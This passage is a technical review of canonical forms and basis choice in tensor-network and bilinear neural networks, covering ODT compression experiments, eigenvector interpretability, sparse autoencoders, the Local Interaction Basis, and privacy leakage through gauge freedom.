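Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on their three-layer classifier for the SVHN house numbers. ODT brings a stack of bilinear layers into canonical form and compresses it. The classifier has 256-dimensional internal vectors and reaches about 85% accuracy, roughly two percentage points below the matching ReLU network. They trained it with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and with random noise added to the greyscale pictures.

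### How much ODT could remove

The network's four bonds have 1,024 dimensions in total. Removing about 70% of them, starting with the smallest Schmidt values, left the accuracy unchanged, and removing about 90% lowered it only slightly. Although the Frobenius norm does not depend on the data, the directions ranked lowest hardly matter for real photographs.

Part of this compression would be possible in any classifier with ten outputs. The unembedding has ten rows, so at most ten of the 256 Schmidt values on the highest bond can be nonzero. Removing the other 246 dimensions causes no error, and they make up about a third of what Dooms and colleagues removed at the 70% mark.

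The loss changed less smoothly than the accuracy. It dipped after about 90% of the dimensions had been removed, so the network briefly improved as it shrank. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, and that removing part of this tail may do more harm than removing all of it.

They also compared the bonds by effective dimension, a count that gives little weight to small values. Pearce and colleagues use a common version of it for eigenvalues λ,

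(Σ|λ|)² / Σλ²,

which is 10 for ten equal values and close to 1 if a single value dominates. The results for the bonds, from the lowest to the highest, were as follows:

| Bond | SVD of each layer separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Above the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Above the first layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Above the second layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Above the third layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The network may need more than two directions even where the effective dimension is 2.1. The four ODT values add up to about 24, but the network had around 300 dimensions at full accuracy and around 100 when accuracy had dropped slightly. Many directions with small Schmidt values therefore seem to matter together, although each contributes little to the norm.

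### Why the first layers are nearly linear

The two smallest values in the ODT column are mostly due to the constant 1 that Dooms and colleagues append to the input. ODT allows the constant to mix with other coordinates, but in this network it kept its own direction. In the first two layers, products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the layer's tensor. Multiplying a coordinate by 1 leaves it unchanged, so these layers mostly add up coordinates from the bond below.

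A simple model shows how this leads to such small effective dimensions. Suppose that the first two layers are exactly linear and that the third multiplies pairs of coordinates, using 14 directions equally. The output is then quadratic in the picture. The tree form of the network has eight inputs at the bottom, and each quadratic term fills two of them with pixels and six with constants. The constant therefore accounts for ¾ of the squared norm on the lowest bond, ½ on the next bond, which has four copies, and none on the third. With λ as the squared Schmidt values, the formula gives effective dimensions of 1.8, 3.7 and 14, close to the measured 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3.

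The number 14 in this model comes from the paper. Leaving out the constant, Dooms and colleagues found an effective dimension of about 14 for every layer, and they believe that this reflects the intrinsic dimensionality of the dataset. (It can only apply to the bonds that feed the three layers, because the highest bond has at most ten nonzero values.)

The match also suggests that the ODT column counts squared Schmidt values. For the same model, unsquared values would give 7.5, 11.2 and 14. If the SVD column counts unsquared singular values, the table exaggerates the difference between the two methods. Even then, the SVD values for these bonds would be 7 to 15 times the model's, so the low rank is real.

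Near-linearity also explains why the middle layers look sparse after ODT. In a purely linear layer, the first sweep of ODT turns the map between the two bonds into an isometry, and the second sweep chooses matching bases on both sides. If the Schmidt values differ, every direction above the layer is a copy of exactly one direction below it, and all other entries are zero. This would happen even if none of the directions meant anything to a person, so the sparse pattern confirms that the layers are almost linear but is not separate evidence that ODT has found meaningful parts.

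The approximation is limited because the norm of the other products is still about a third of the total if the 90% refers to the squared norm, or 44% if it refers to the norm itself. Dooms and colleagues did not report how accurate the network would be if its first two layers were made exactly linear.

If the approximation is good, however, most of the multiplication happens in the third layer, and the network is close to a linear map followed by a single bilinear layer. Consistent with this, a network with one bilinear layer is almost as accurate as one with three, while a purely linear model is far worse. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about networks in which multiplication happens in several layers, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret.

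### Edge detectors and digits

To see what the directions on the lowest bond respond to, Dooms and colleagues displayed the corresponding rows of the embedding, which they call atoms, as pictures. Some of the most important atoms are edge detectors, which respond to a boundary between light and dark in one part of the picture, and others look like rough digits. The figure shows the six highest-ranked atoms rather than a hand-picked selection. The third layer combines many atoms, and its tensor is denser than those of the two layers below.

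For each digit, Dooms and colleagues then found the eigenvectors of the matrix that the third layer uses to compute that digit's score. They traced these back to the pixels, treating the first two layers as linear, which produced the clearest pictures in the paper. The top eigenvector usually resembles a typical example of the digit, and the second often picks out its most noticeable stroke. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to strokes that would turn the digit into another one. For example, one for the digit 5 responds to a stroke that would close the top part and make the 5 look like a 9.

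These eigenvectors differ from the bond directions that ODT selects. Rotating a bond also rotates each digit's matrix, so the traced eigenvectors produce the same pictures in every orthonormal basis. The first sweep of ODT would have been enough to obtain them. The second sweep showed that the lower layers are nearly linear, which justifies tracing the eigenvectors back in this way. The digit pictures therefore support using eigenvectors for named outputs, but they are not evidence that Schmidt vectors are features.

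Dooms and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to explain single predictions. In one picture, a 3 looked almost like a 9, and the feature with the largest positive effect was for the digit 9. The network still narrowly chose 3 because many small negative features lowered the score for 9, so the top feature alone would have led to the wrong prediction.

### How Dooms and colleagues tested meaning

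The network's low rank was measured, but the descriptions "edge detector" and "proto-digit" are based on looking at pictures. Truncation intervenes in the network, but it removes hundreds of directions at once, and the accuracy afterwards depends only on the space that the remaining directions span. We could rotate these directions among themselves, adjust the neighbouring cores and have exactly the same classifier, so the accuracy is not evidence for one set of axes over another.

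One could test a single direction by removing it and checking whether the resulting errors match its description. For example, if a direction detects the vertical stroke on the left of a 6, removing it should mainly affect digits with such a stroke. Repeating the test on randomly rotated directions would show whether the Schmidt basis does better than other bases of the same space. Dooms and colleagues report neither test, and they did not train more networks to see whether the same atoms reappear.

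Gauderis and colleagues, who include the ODT paper's two lead authors, have since proposed a stricter standard. An explanation of a component must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component computes, up to a chosen tolerance. The label "edge detector" falls well short because it leaves out the edge's position, orientation and strength. They also warn that compressing a network can make its parts harder to interpret. To link compression with understanding, they rely on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, and they build this conjecture into their measure of complexity.

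### Eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer

For a single bilinear layer, the evidence is better. Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one such layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. For each class, the layer computes a score xᵀQx with a symmetric matrix Q, where x is the embedded picture. In terms of the eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors v_i of Q, the score is

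Σ λ_i (v_i·x)².

The terms do not interact, so their effects add exactly. With the output fixed, Q is a two-index tensor, and its eigenvectors are also its Schmidt vectors as long as no two eigenvalues have the same absolute value.

For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part of the digit. The top eigenvectors for clothes detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Because each term contains a square, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its negative.

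Without noise in the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the border, a sign that the network had overfitted. With more noise, they looked more like digits. Dooms and colleagues also trained with noise, which may partly explain why their atoms are so easy to recognise.

Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared their eigenvectors of the same rank. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (angles of 37 to 26 degrees). Two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST pictures typically have a cosine similarity of a few hundredths. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by 0.01%.

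Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a task where they knew in advance what it should compute. The task came from a challenge Stephen Casper had set for interpretability researchers, in which a network labels a picture "true" if it closely resembles either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. The trained network's weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the target image. This is an easy case because the task needs only one component, so there is no second one for it to mix with. The task also suits a bilinear layer particularly well, since (v·x)² is large for both an image and its negative.

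They also added masks to test pictures. They constructed these masks from the weights, without running the network, using the ten top positive eigenvectors of a digit. Each mask activates one eigenvector and leaves the other nine at zero. Masks made for the digit 3 lowered the accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3.

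This is the best causal evidence so far for directions obtained from the weights of a bilinear layer, but it tests whether the directions affect the output, not whether their descriptions are accurate. The formula for the score already guarantees that activating an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue raises the score for its digit. The experiment shows that this effect is strong enough to change the network's answers. It does not show that an eigenvector described as "top stroke of a 5" responds only to top strokes, and the masks themselves do not look like digits.

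The eigenvectors also depend on the gauge of the embedding. Pearce and colleagues computed them in the coordinates of the embedded picture and used the embedding to turn them back into pixels. The eigenvectors are perpendicular in those coordinates, so any change of gauge other than a rotation would give different ones. ODT avoids this problem by first making the embedding an isometry. The agreement between training runs suggests that training picks a similar gauge each time, at least for the top eigenvectors.

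### Directions without named outputs

The eigenvectors for a digit start from a labeled output, but outputs in the middle of a deep network have no labels. Pearce and colleagues also tried a method that does not need labels. They flattened the layer's tensor into a matrix with outputs as rows and pairs of inputs as columns, and took its SVD. This is the Schmidt decomposition at the cut between the output and the two inputs, so it is the closest of their experiments to a canonical form.

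The most important output direction roughly separates digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. The second direction depends on which way the top stroke runs. Pearce and colleagues write that the directions correspond "somewhat" to meaningful concepts, but that a single digit sometimes dominates a direction and the less important directions are harder to describe. For MNIST, they did not find the result much more interpretable than the eigenvectors for each digit. They expect the method to be more useful when there are many outputs.

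Another experiment shows that single bond coordinates can easily look meaningful. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, trained an MNIST classifier in which one layer's weight matrix is a tensor train with two cores and a bond of dimension 32. For each bond coordinate, they took the 100 test images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest, computed the share of the most common digit in each group, and kept the larger share. This share averaged 0.83 over all coordinates and five training runs. For several coordinates it reached 1.00, meaning that all 100 images in that group showed the same digit.

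Hamreras and colleagues measured these coordinates in the gauge that training produced, not in canonical form. They state that bond features are not inherently more selective than those of an ordinary layer. The bond comes after two ReLU layers in a network that classifies 97.9% of the test pictures correctly, so the digits are probably already well separated there. Many different directions might then have a single digit at one end. A high score of this kind would support the Schmidt basis only if random bases of the same bond scored lower.

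### Sentiment and negation in a language model

Pearce and colleagues also examined single bilinear layers inside transformers. The inputs and outputs of a middle layer have no names of their own, so the team labeled them with directions, usually called latents, found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of latents from the network's activations, with only a few active at a time, so finding them requires data.

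In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a latent that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely to follow. The layer activates it only when a negation occurs together with negative sentiment, so it computes something close to a product of the two inputs. They say that they cherry-picked this example.

The matrix for this latent has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign are what we should expect from a product. If n measures negation and s measures negative sentiment, along perpendicular directions of unit length, then

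n·s = ½[((n+s)/√2)² − ((n−s)/√2)²].

The eigenvectors of a product are therefore the sum and the difference of its two factors. Pearce and colleagues report that a sentiment latent alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and that their effects cancel. An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's true activation, and 0.76 for large activations. So the eigenvectors span the right plane, but the two inputs that a person would name lie between them. The same mixing occurs in constructed tensors.

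The Schmidt values 0.66 and 0.62 are also close together, so the axes within this plane may be unstable. If the two values were exactly equal, the directions for negation and sentiment would be as valid a choice of axes as their sum and difference.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for many latents in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, counting only inputs on which the latent was active. With two eigenvectors, most latents exceeded 0.75. But the result depends strongly on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while improving the reconstruction only slightly. The low rank in these experiments therefore depends on both the layer and the learned latents.

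### Stable subspaces and unstable directions

A feature that a network uses should not depend too much on the settings of the method that finds it. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (May 2026) examines this dependence for autoencoders whose latents are quadratic functions of the activations. The experiments use the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an openly available language model. Each autoencoder has 8,192 latents, and each latent has a symmetric matrix of the kind a bilinear layer uses to compute an output.

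The paper compares autoencoders that differ only in how strongly training rewards sparse activations. Under the best pairing, the latents of two autoencoders agree by only 15–50%, but the spaces spanned by all their latents agree by more than 90% if the sparsity levels are similar. This is far more than chance, since two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces of the 524,800-dimensional space of symmetric matrices would overlap by less than 2%.

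Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, had found a similar pattern in an older Qwen model. Two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights agreed by more than 99% as a whole. Across sparsity settings, individual latents agreed by 50–60%, which is better than it looks because an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 65–80% on this measure. Overall agreement also dropped significantly between the sparsest and the densest autoencoders, so even the subspace is stable only within limits.

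Dooms and Gauderis consider the consistency of the whole more important than that of the individual latents, since rotating or combining quadratic latents gives other quadratic latents. This is a good argument for calculations that give the same result in every basis, but it does not support the claim that a particular latent represents a particular concept.

These results are only indirect evidence about canonical forms. The autoencoders learn dictionaries from activations, and training can produce different dictionaries for the same network. ODT uses no data and has no sparsity setting, so the weights alone determine its directions, apart from signs and ties. A dictionary also has more latents than the activations have dimensions, and its latents may overlap, while Schmidt vectors are orthogonal. Some disagreement between the autoencoders is expected anyway, because different sparsity penalties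 reward different latents.

In both cases, a space can be much better determined than the directions within it, as also happens when Schmidt values are nearly equal. The closest thing to a direct test is Pearce and colleagues' comparison of training runs, in which individual directions agreed well. But it covers single layers, and its clearest result is for the top eigenvector of each digit. To settle the question for deep stacks, someone would have to train the same network several times, apply ODT to each copy and compare both the Schmidt vectors and the spaces they span.

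The manifolds paper also gives a reason not to restrict each latent to a single direction. When each latent in its autoencoders can combine only a few squared directions, most latents need no more than about five dimensions, but many need more than one. For example, one latent that is active on years spreads them over several directions. The paper infers what a latent means from the texts that activate it most strongly, and leaves causal tests to future work.

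### No tests of ODT on transformers

No later paper appears to have applied the complete ODT procedure, or a comparable canonical form, to a trained transformer. In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues count only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse the multilinear structure of language models itself. The main text of the 2026 paper by Gauderis and colleagues develops theory and reports no new ODT experiment. It cites the house-number study and the study by Hamreras and colleagues as early results suggesting that tensor networks could make such analyses tractable at scale.

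The size of large models and their non-polynomial parts explain some of this gap, but smaller tests are still possible. A bilinear stack trained on a task that requires multiplication in several successive layers would be enough to see what ODT's directions look like when the middle of the network is not close to linear.

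## What other rules can choose the basis of a bond?

The canonical forms order the directions on a bond by how much they contribute to the norm of T. We could instead choose the basis with the smallest weights, the one whose directions matter most on real data, or the one with the most zeros. We could also keep the basis that training produced.

### The smallest weights

Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022), in *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, choose the gauge with the smallest sum of squares. For a chain with open ends, they minimise

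‖P_k‖² + ‖Q_k‖²

at every cut, where P_k and Q_k are the two halves of the chain multiplied out. Shrinking P_k along a bond direction stretches Q_k along the same direction, so the minimum is a balance between the halves:

P_kᵀP_k = Q_kQ_kᵀ.

For the first bond of e1⊗e1⊗e1 + ½ e2⊗e2⊗e2, the sum is 12.5 in the scrambled gauge from the worked example, 3.25 after the QR sweep, and 3 in the minimal canonical form. In general, the minimum is twice the sum of the Schmidt values. The Vidal form reaches this minimum if we split each Λ evenly, multiplying √Λ into the core on each side.

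Rotating the bond leaves the sum at 3, so this rule alone does not determine the axes. We can choose them by diagonalising the matrix that the two halves now share, but its eigenvectors are the Schmidt directions. In a network without loops, the rule therefore changes only the lengths on the bond.

It is more useful in networks with loops, where cutting one bond does not separate the network and there are no Schmidt values. Suppose that copies of one core M form a ring, so that T(i1,...,iN) is the trace of M[i1]...M[iN]. The balance condition becomes

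Σ_i M[i] M[i]ᵀ = Σ_i M[i]ᵀ M[i].

For example, let M[1] have rows (1,1) and (0,0), and let M[2] have rows (0,1) and (0,1). Then T is 1 if all the indices are equal and 0 otherwise. The two off-diagonal entries do not affect T. The gauge matrix with diagonal entries ε and 1 shrinks both of them to ε, so the sum of squares is 2 + 2ε². No invertible matrix reaches the infimum of 2, so Acuaviva and colleagues also allow limits of gauge changes. In the limit, both matrices are diagonal, which shows that T is a sum of two separate terms. The usual canonical forms for rings need an extra step to remove such off-diagonal entries.

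The same definition works for grids in two or more dimensions, where no earlier canonical form covered every tensor. The resulting form always exists and is unique up to rotations (unitary matrices for complex tensors). The support for it is so far mathematical; Acuaviva and colleagues suggest that it could make numerical methods more stable, but leave this to future work.

The least-norm rule could also give a residual stream a single basis, which ODT generally does not. If one matrix X acts on the whole stream and there is no normalisation, the sum of squared weights is smallest when

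Σ W_out W_outᵀ = Σ W_inᵀ W_in,

where W_out runs over the matrices that add to the stream and W_in over those that take it as input. The eigenvectors of this matrix form an ordered basis for the stream. However, the order depends on the sizes of individual weight matrices, so a direction can rank high even if later layers cancel its effect on the output.

Weight decay during training has a similar effect, which we can calculate for the shortest chain, T = PQ. Under plain gradient descent in very small steps, PᵀP and QQᵀ change by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Adding weight decay at rate λ multiplies this difference by e^(−2λt) after training time t, so long training moves the gauge towards the one with the smallest weights, again without fixing the axes. In longer chains, weight decay balances neighbouring cores, while the minimal canonical form balances whole halves,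 so the two can differ. The calculation is not exact for Adam, a common training method that rescales the step for each weight separately.

### Directions that matter on data

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, choose a basis using a network's activations and their effect on the next layer. Their method, LIB, also works for networks with ordinary activation functions. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and proceeds as follows:

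1. In each layer, subtract the mean activation and run a principal component analysis (PCA) over the dataset. Drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the others to variance 1.
2. Move backwards from the last layer. For every input, compute how strongly each direction in the current layer affects each LIB direction in the next one. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian.
3. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs and take the SVD. The right singular vectors are the new basis. Drop those with singular values near zero, and scale the others by their singular values.

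(In the last layer, LIB uses only PCA, without rescaling.)

The first step resembles the upward sweep of ODT, and the other two resemble the downward sweep. In a purely linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the two methods give the same directions. In other networks, LIB also accounts for the scales and correlations of the inputs, and for derivatives that vary from input to input. Its result does not depend on the starting gauge and, for a given dataset, is unique up to signs if the singular values differ. But like any ranking based on data, LIB can drop a direction that matters only for inputs missing from the dataset.

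Bushnaq and colleagues expected this basis to leave fewer interactions between neighbouring layers. They note that the SVD gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but have not proved this for a whole dataset. To measure sparsity, they removed interactions from weakest to strongest and counted how many the network needed to keep its accuracy.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on transformers that add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks usually represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good basis direction should contain mostly one frequency. Over five training runs, the PCA basis of the middle layer contained about 14 directions that seemed irrelevant to the output, and the LIB basis contained 3. But LIB did not consistently separate the frequencies better. The researchers took the ten leading directions in each of three layers and counted those with more than 90%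 of their variance at one frequency. LIB and PCA had equal counts in three training runs. PCA had more in another, by 16 to 14, and LIB had more in the last, by 13 to 5.

LIB was therefore better at deciding which directions to drop, but its axes within the remaining space were better in only one run.

The results were clearer for small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer and every run. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions.

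Bushnaq and colleagues then tested their description of this direction by replacing each picture's value along it with the average for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some of this gain must come from giving the network the right category. But if the direction had also carried much other information the network needed, the replacement would have destroyed it, so the test supports their description.

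LIB worked much less well on two language models, GPT2-small and the smaller TinyStories-1M. In GPT2-small, the first four directions represented a word's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. The other directions were not particularly interpretable, and PCA gave very similar results. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain the texts that activated it moderately. In both bases, 80–95% of interactions could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB did slightly better.

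Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB in its current form is not applicable to large language models. They also found features from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than LIB's. Superposition may be one reason, because LIB's central assumption is false if a layer has more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and coauthor Dan Braun later worked on decomposing a network's parameters instead of its activations.

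### Sparse weights or activations

Another option is to rotate a bond's basis until most entries of the neighbouring cores are zero, or until each direction is active on only a few inputs. The ODT paper recommends combining its method with a search for sparsity.

Rotations do not change the sum of squares, so it cannot distinguish between orthonormal bases. A common choice is to minimise the sum of absolute values instead, which rotations can change. For example, (1,0) and (0.6,0.8) both have length 1, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.4.

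It can also break a tie between equal Schmidt values. The tensor that tests whether four bits contain an even number of ones has two natural bases, and the canonical form allows both, as well as everything in between. The number of nonzero entries in its four cores depends on the basis:

| Basis on all three bonds | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|
| State basis ("even" and "odd") | 12 |
| Sign basis (a constant and a changing sign) | 16 |
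| Halfway between the two | 20 |

Sparsity therefore selects the state basis.

In other cases, sparsity selects directions that match no component. The tensor a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗b, with a = (2,1)/√5 and b = (2,−1)/√5, has two overlapping components. If we use a and b as the basis of both bonds, the three cores have 12 nonzero entries. In the Schmidt basis they have 8, because the sum and difference of a and b happen to lie along the input axes. This rule depends on which cores we count and on the basis of the outer indices, so the result would be different if we counted only the middle core or rotated the inputs.

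For sparse activations, we need a measure that does not reward simply making every activation smaller. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* uses one with this property. If z lists the activations of one latent on n inputs, after subtracting a learned offset, its density is

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1),

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the length. The density is 0 if the latent is active on one input and 1 if it is equally active on all of them.

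We could use the same measure on a bond. Suppose two directions are each active on 10 of 100 inputs, never on the same input, and always with the same strength. With the offset at zero, each has a density of 0.24. If we rotate the basis by 45 degrees, each new direction is active on 20 inputs and has a density of 0.39. Minimising the density would therefore recover the original directions. But it would not help with a quantity that is active on almost every input, such as a running sum. If the activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution, every rotation of the basis gives the same density.

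A sparse basis is at best unique up to order and signs, and no single SVD finds it in general. A program has to search the rotations for it, and different starting points may lead to different answers. The evidence from trained networks is indirect and comes from disagreement between autoencoders trained with different sparsity settings.

### The basis that training produced

Keeping the basis that training produced requires no calculation and leaves no gauge freedom. The raw weights can also contain information about how the network was trained, which converting them to a canonical form may remove.

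Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, show how this happens in a network with a single neuron. Before its activation function, the neuron computes

w·x + v·c + b,

where x determines the correct answer and c is an irrelevant input with the same value, 1 or −1, in all the training data. The gradient for v is c times the gradient for b. If c = 1, v and b change by equal amounts, so v − b stays constant while training pushes v + b towards zero. If c = −1, v + b stays constant and v − b goes to zero.

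Starting from v = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the weights would end at (0.1, −0.1) in the first case and (0.2, 0.2) in the second. Someone who saw only the signs of the weights could tell which value c had in the training data.

This is not quite gauge freedom, because the two networks compute different functions. If we give the first one c = −1, its sum shifts by −0.2. The difference PᵀP − QQᵀ from the weight decay calculation is a true example of gauge freedom. Without weight decay, it keeps its initial value, so two networks with the same T can have different values of it, which shows that they started from different weights.

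A canonical form can remove traces of this second kind. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues prove that if the function alone determines the parameters, an attacker who sees the parameters can learn nothing more than one with unlimited access to the function, who could compute the same parameters. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) lists this use for privacy among the notable consequences of gauge freedom.

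The proof requires a form with no gauge freedom, but forms based on the SVD still allow sign changes. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues therefore define a "univocal" form built from entries of T without an SVD. It describes every beginning of the index string as a combination of a few reference beginnings.

The sum of bits shows how this works. The references are a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. If s is the sum so far, the univocal form passes

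(1 − s, s)

along the middle bonds. This is easier to read than the Schmidt coordinates s + 12.75 and s − 12.75, although its purpose is privacy. Other reference beginnings would give other coordinates. The construction fails if certain small matrices of entries are not invertible, but this happens only for exceptional tensors. *TensorKrowch* (2023), a software library for tensor networks, can compute both this form and the ordinary canonical forms.

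### Experiments on privacy

In their 2025 work on tensorization, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested how much a network's trained parameters reveal about its training data. They trained thousands of small neural networks to classify recorded voices as male or female. The speakers had English or Canadian accents, in proportions that varied between training sets. The researchers then used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to try to infer the more common accent from a network's parameters. These attacks were almost 100% accurate, even when the accents were split 60 to 40.

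Pareja Monturiol and colleagues then used the outputs of each network to build a tensor train, which they trained briefly on a small separate dataset. Accuracy on the original task fell from about 82% to 78–80%. Attacks on the tensor-train cores became more accurate as the imbalance between accents grew, much like attacks that used only the model's answers. After the researchers inserted random orthogonal matrices on the bonds, the accuracy of attacks on the cores fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

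The fall to 50% came from a random gauge. A canonical form would not have been enough here, because the outputs depended on the common accent, and anything in the function can also appear in its canonical parameters. Random rotations do not remove this information either, and an attacker could look for it by running the model or by bringing the cores back into canonical form. The result shows that a random gauge defeats a simple classifier that uses only the cores.

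In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) tried a similar defence on models that predict whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The attacker tries to determine which of six groups of patients were in the training data. The table gives the share of correct answers, where 0.5 is chance. "Averaged" means that the final coefficients are averaged over repeated training runs.

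| Model | Attack on yes/no answers | Attack on probabilities | Attack on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, averaged | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, single run | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Tensor train built from logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Tensor train built from neural network | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The tensor trains in the table learned only from yes/no answers and had randomised gauges. Even for the smallest group, with 35 patients, attacks on the parameters of the averaged logistic regressions always detected whether the group had been added to a training set of 964 other patients. Attacks on the tensor-train cores did no better than chance.

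However, the scores for logistic regression are weak evidence about gauge freedom. A logistic regression has no hidden bonds, and an attacker can recover its coefficients exactly from sufficiently precise outputs, so its parameters contain no information beyond the function itself. An attacker who knew that a tensor train imitated a logistic regression could estimate the original coefficients from the train's outputs and score 0.75. For the neural networks, attacks on the parameters did worse than attacks on the outputs, the opposite of the result for voices.

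Both experiments measured leaks in ordinary models, which tensor trains then replaced, so they do not show how much the gauge of a directly trained tensor train reveals. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues did train tensor trains on medical records, and report that their defence greatly reduced an attacker's chance of success.

For interpretability, the right basis depends partly on whether we want to explain the function a network computes or how the network came to compute it. A canonical form prevents us from mistaking an accident of training for part of the computation. But someone who wants to know what data a network learned from, or where its weights started, should also keep the original weights.

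### The shortest description

Gauderis and colleagues propose a general criterion for choosing between equivalent decompositions, which is to prefer the one with the shortest total description. The description has three parts:

- the wiring, or how the components connect
- the contents of each component
- the explanation that links these contents to human concepts.

The first two parts together are called the representation complexity, and the third is called the interpretation complexity. Splitting a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces the representation complexity by at least as much as it increases the interpretation complexity. A short description counts only if it also meets the standard of accuracy.

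A change of gauge leaves the wiring as it is, so only the other two parts matter for choosing a basis. The number of bits the cores need depends on the code, which assigns short descriptions to the weights we consider likely. If we expect weights from a Gaussian distribution, the description length grows with the sum of their squares, and the criterion becomes the least-norm rule. With a Laplace distribution, the length grows with the sum of their absolute values, so the criterion favours sparsity.

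The two codes let us compare the earlier rules, but the criterion does not determine which code to use. Gauderis and colleagues advise choosing one that gives short descriptions to representations we expect to be interpretable, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression improves the explanation if the code ranks representations in the same order as their actual ease of interpretation, but we do not know that order for bond directions.

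The two overlapping components a and b show why the third part matters. The Schmidt basis gives 8 nonzero entries, while the basis of a and b gives 12. But a person who already has names for a and b may need a much longer explanation for their sum and difference, which could make the total shorter in the basis of a and b. For someone without these names, the total could still be shorter in the Schmidt basis.

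Gauderis and colleagues largely accept the objection that different aims will select different bases, so that no basis is correct in general. They write that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities, and they leave open how to measure accuracy. One can measure errors on natural data, on data for a particular task, or on inputs changed deliberately to test cause and effect.

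These choices can affect which directions an explanation includes. Suppose one bond direction in an image classifier responds only to a small black diamond that triggers a backdoor. An engineer who measures errors on ordinary pictures can leave this direction out and get a shorter description with no loss of accuracy, but a security auditor who includes pictures with the diamond has to keep it.
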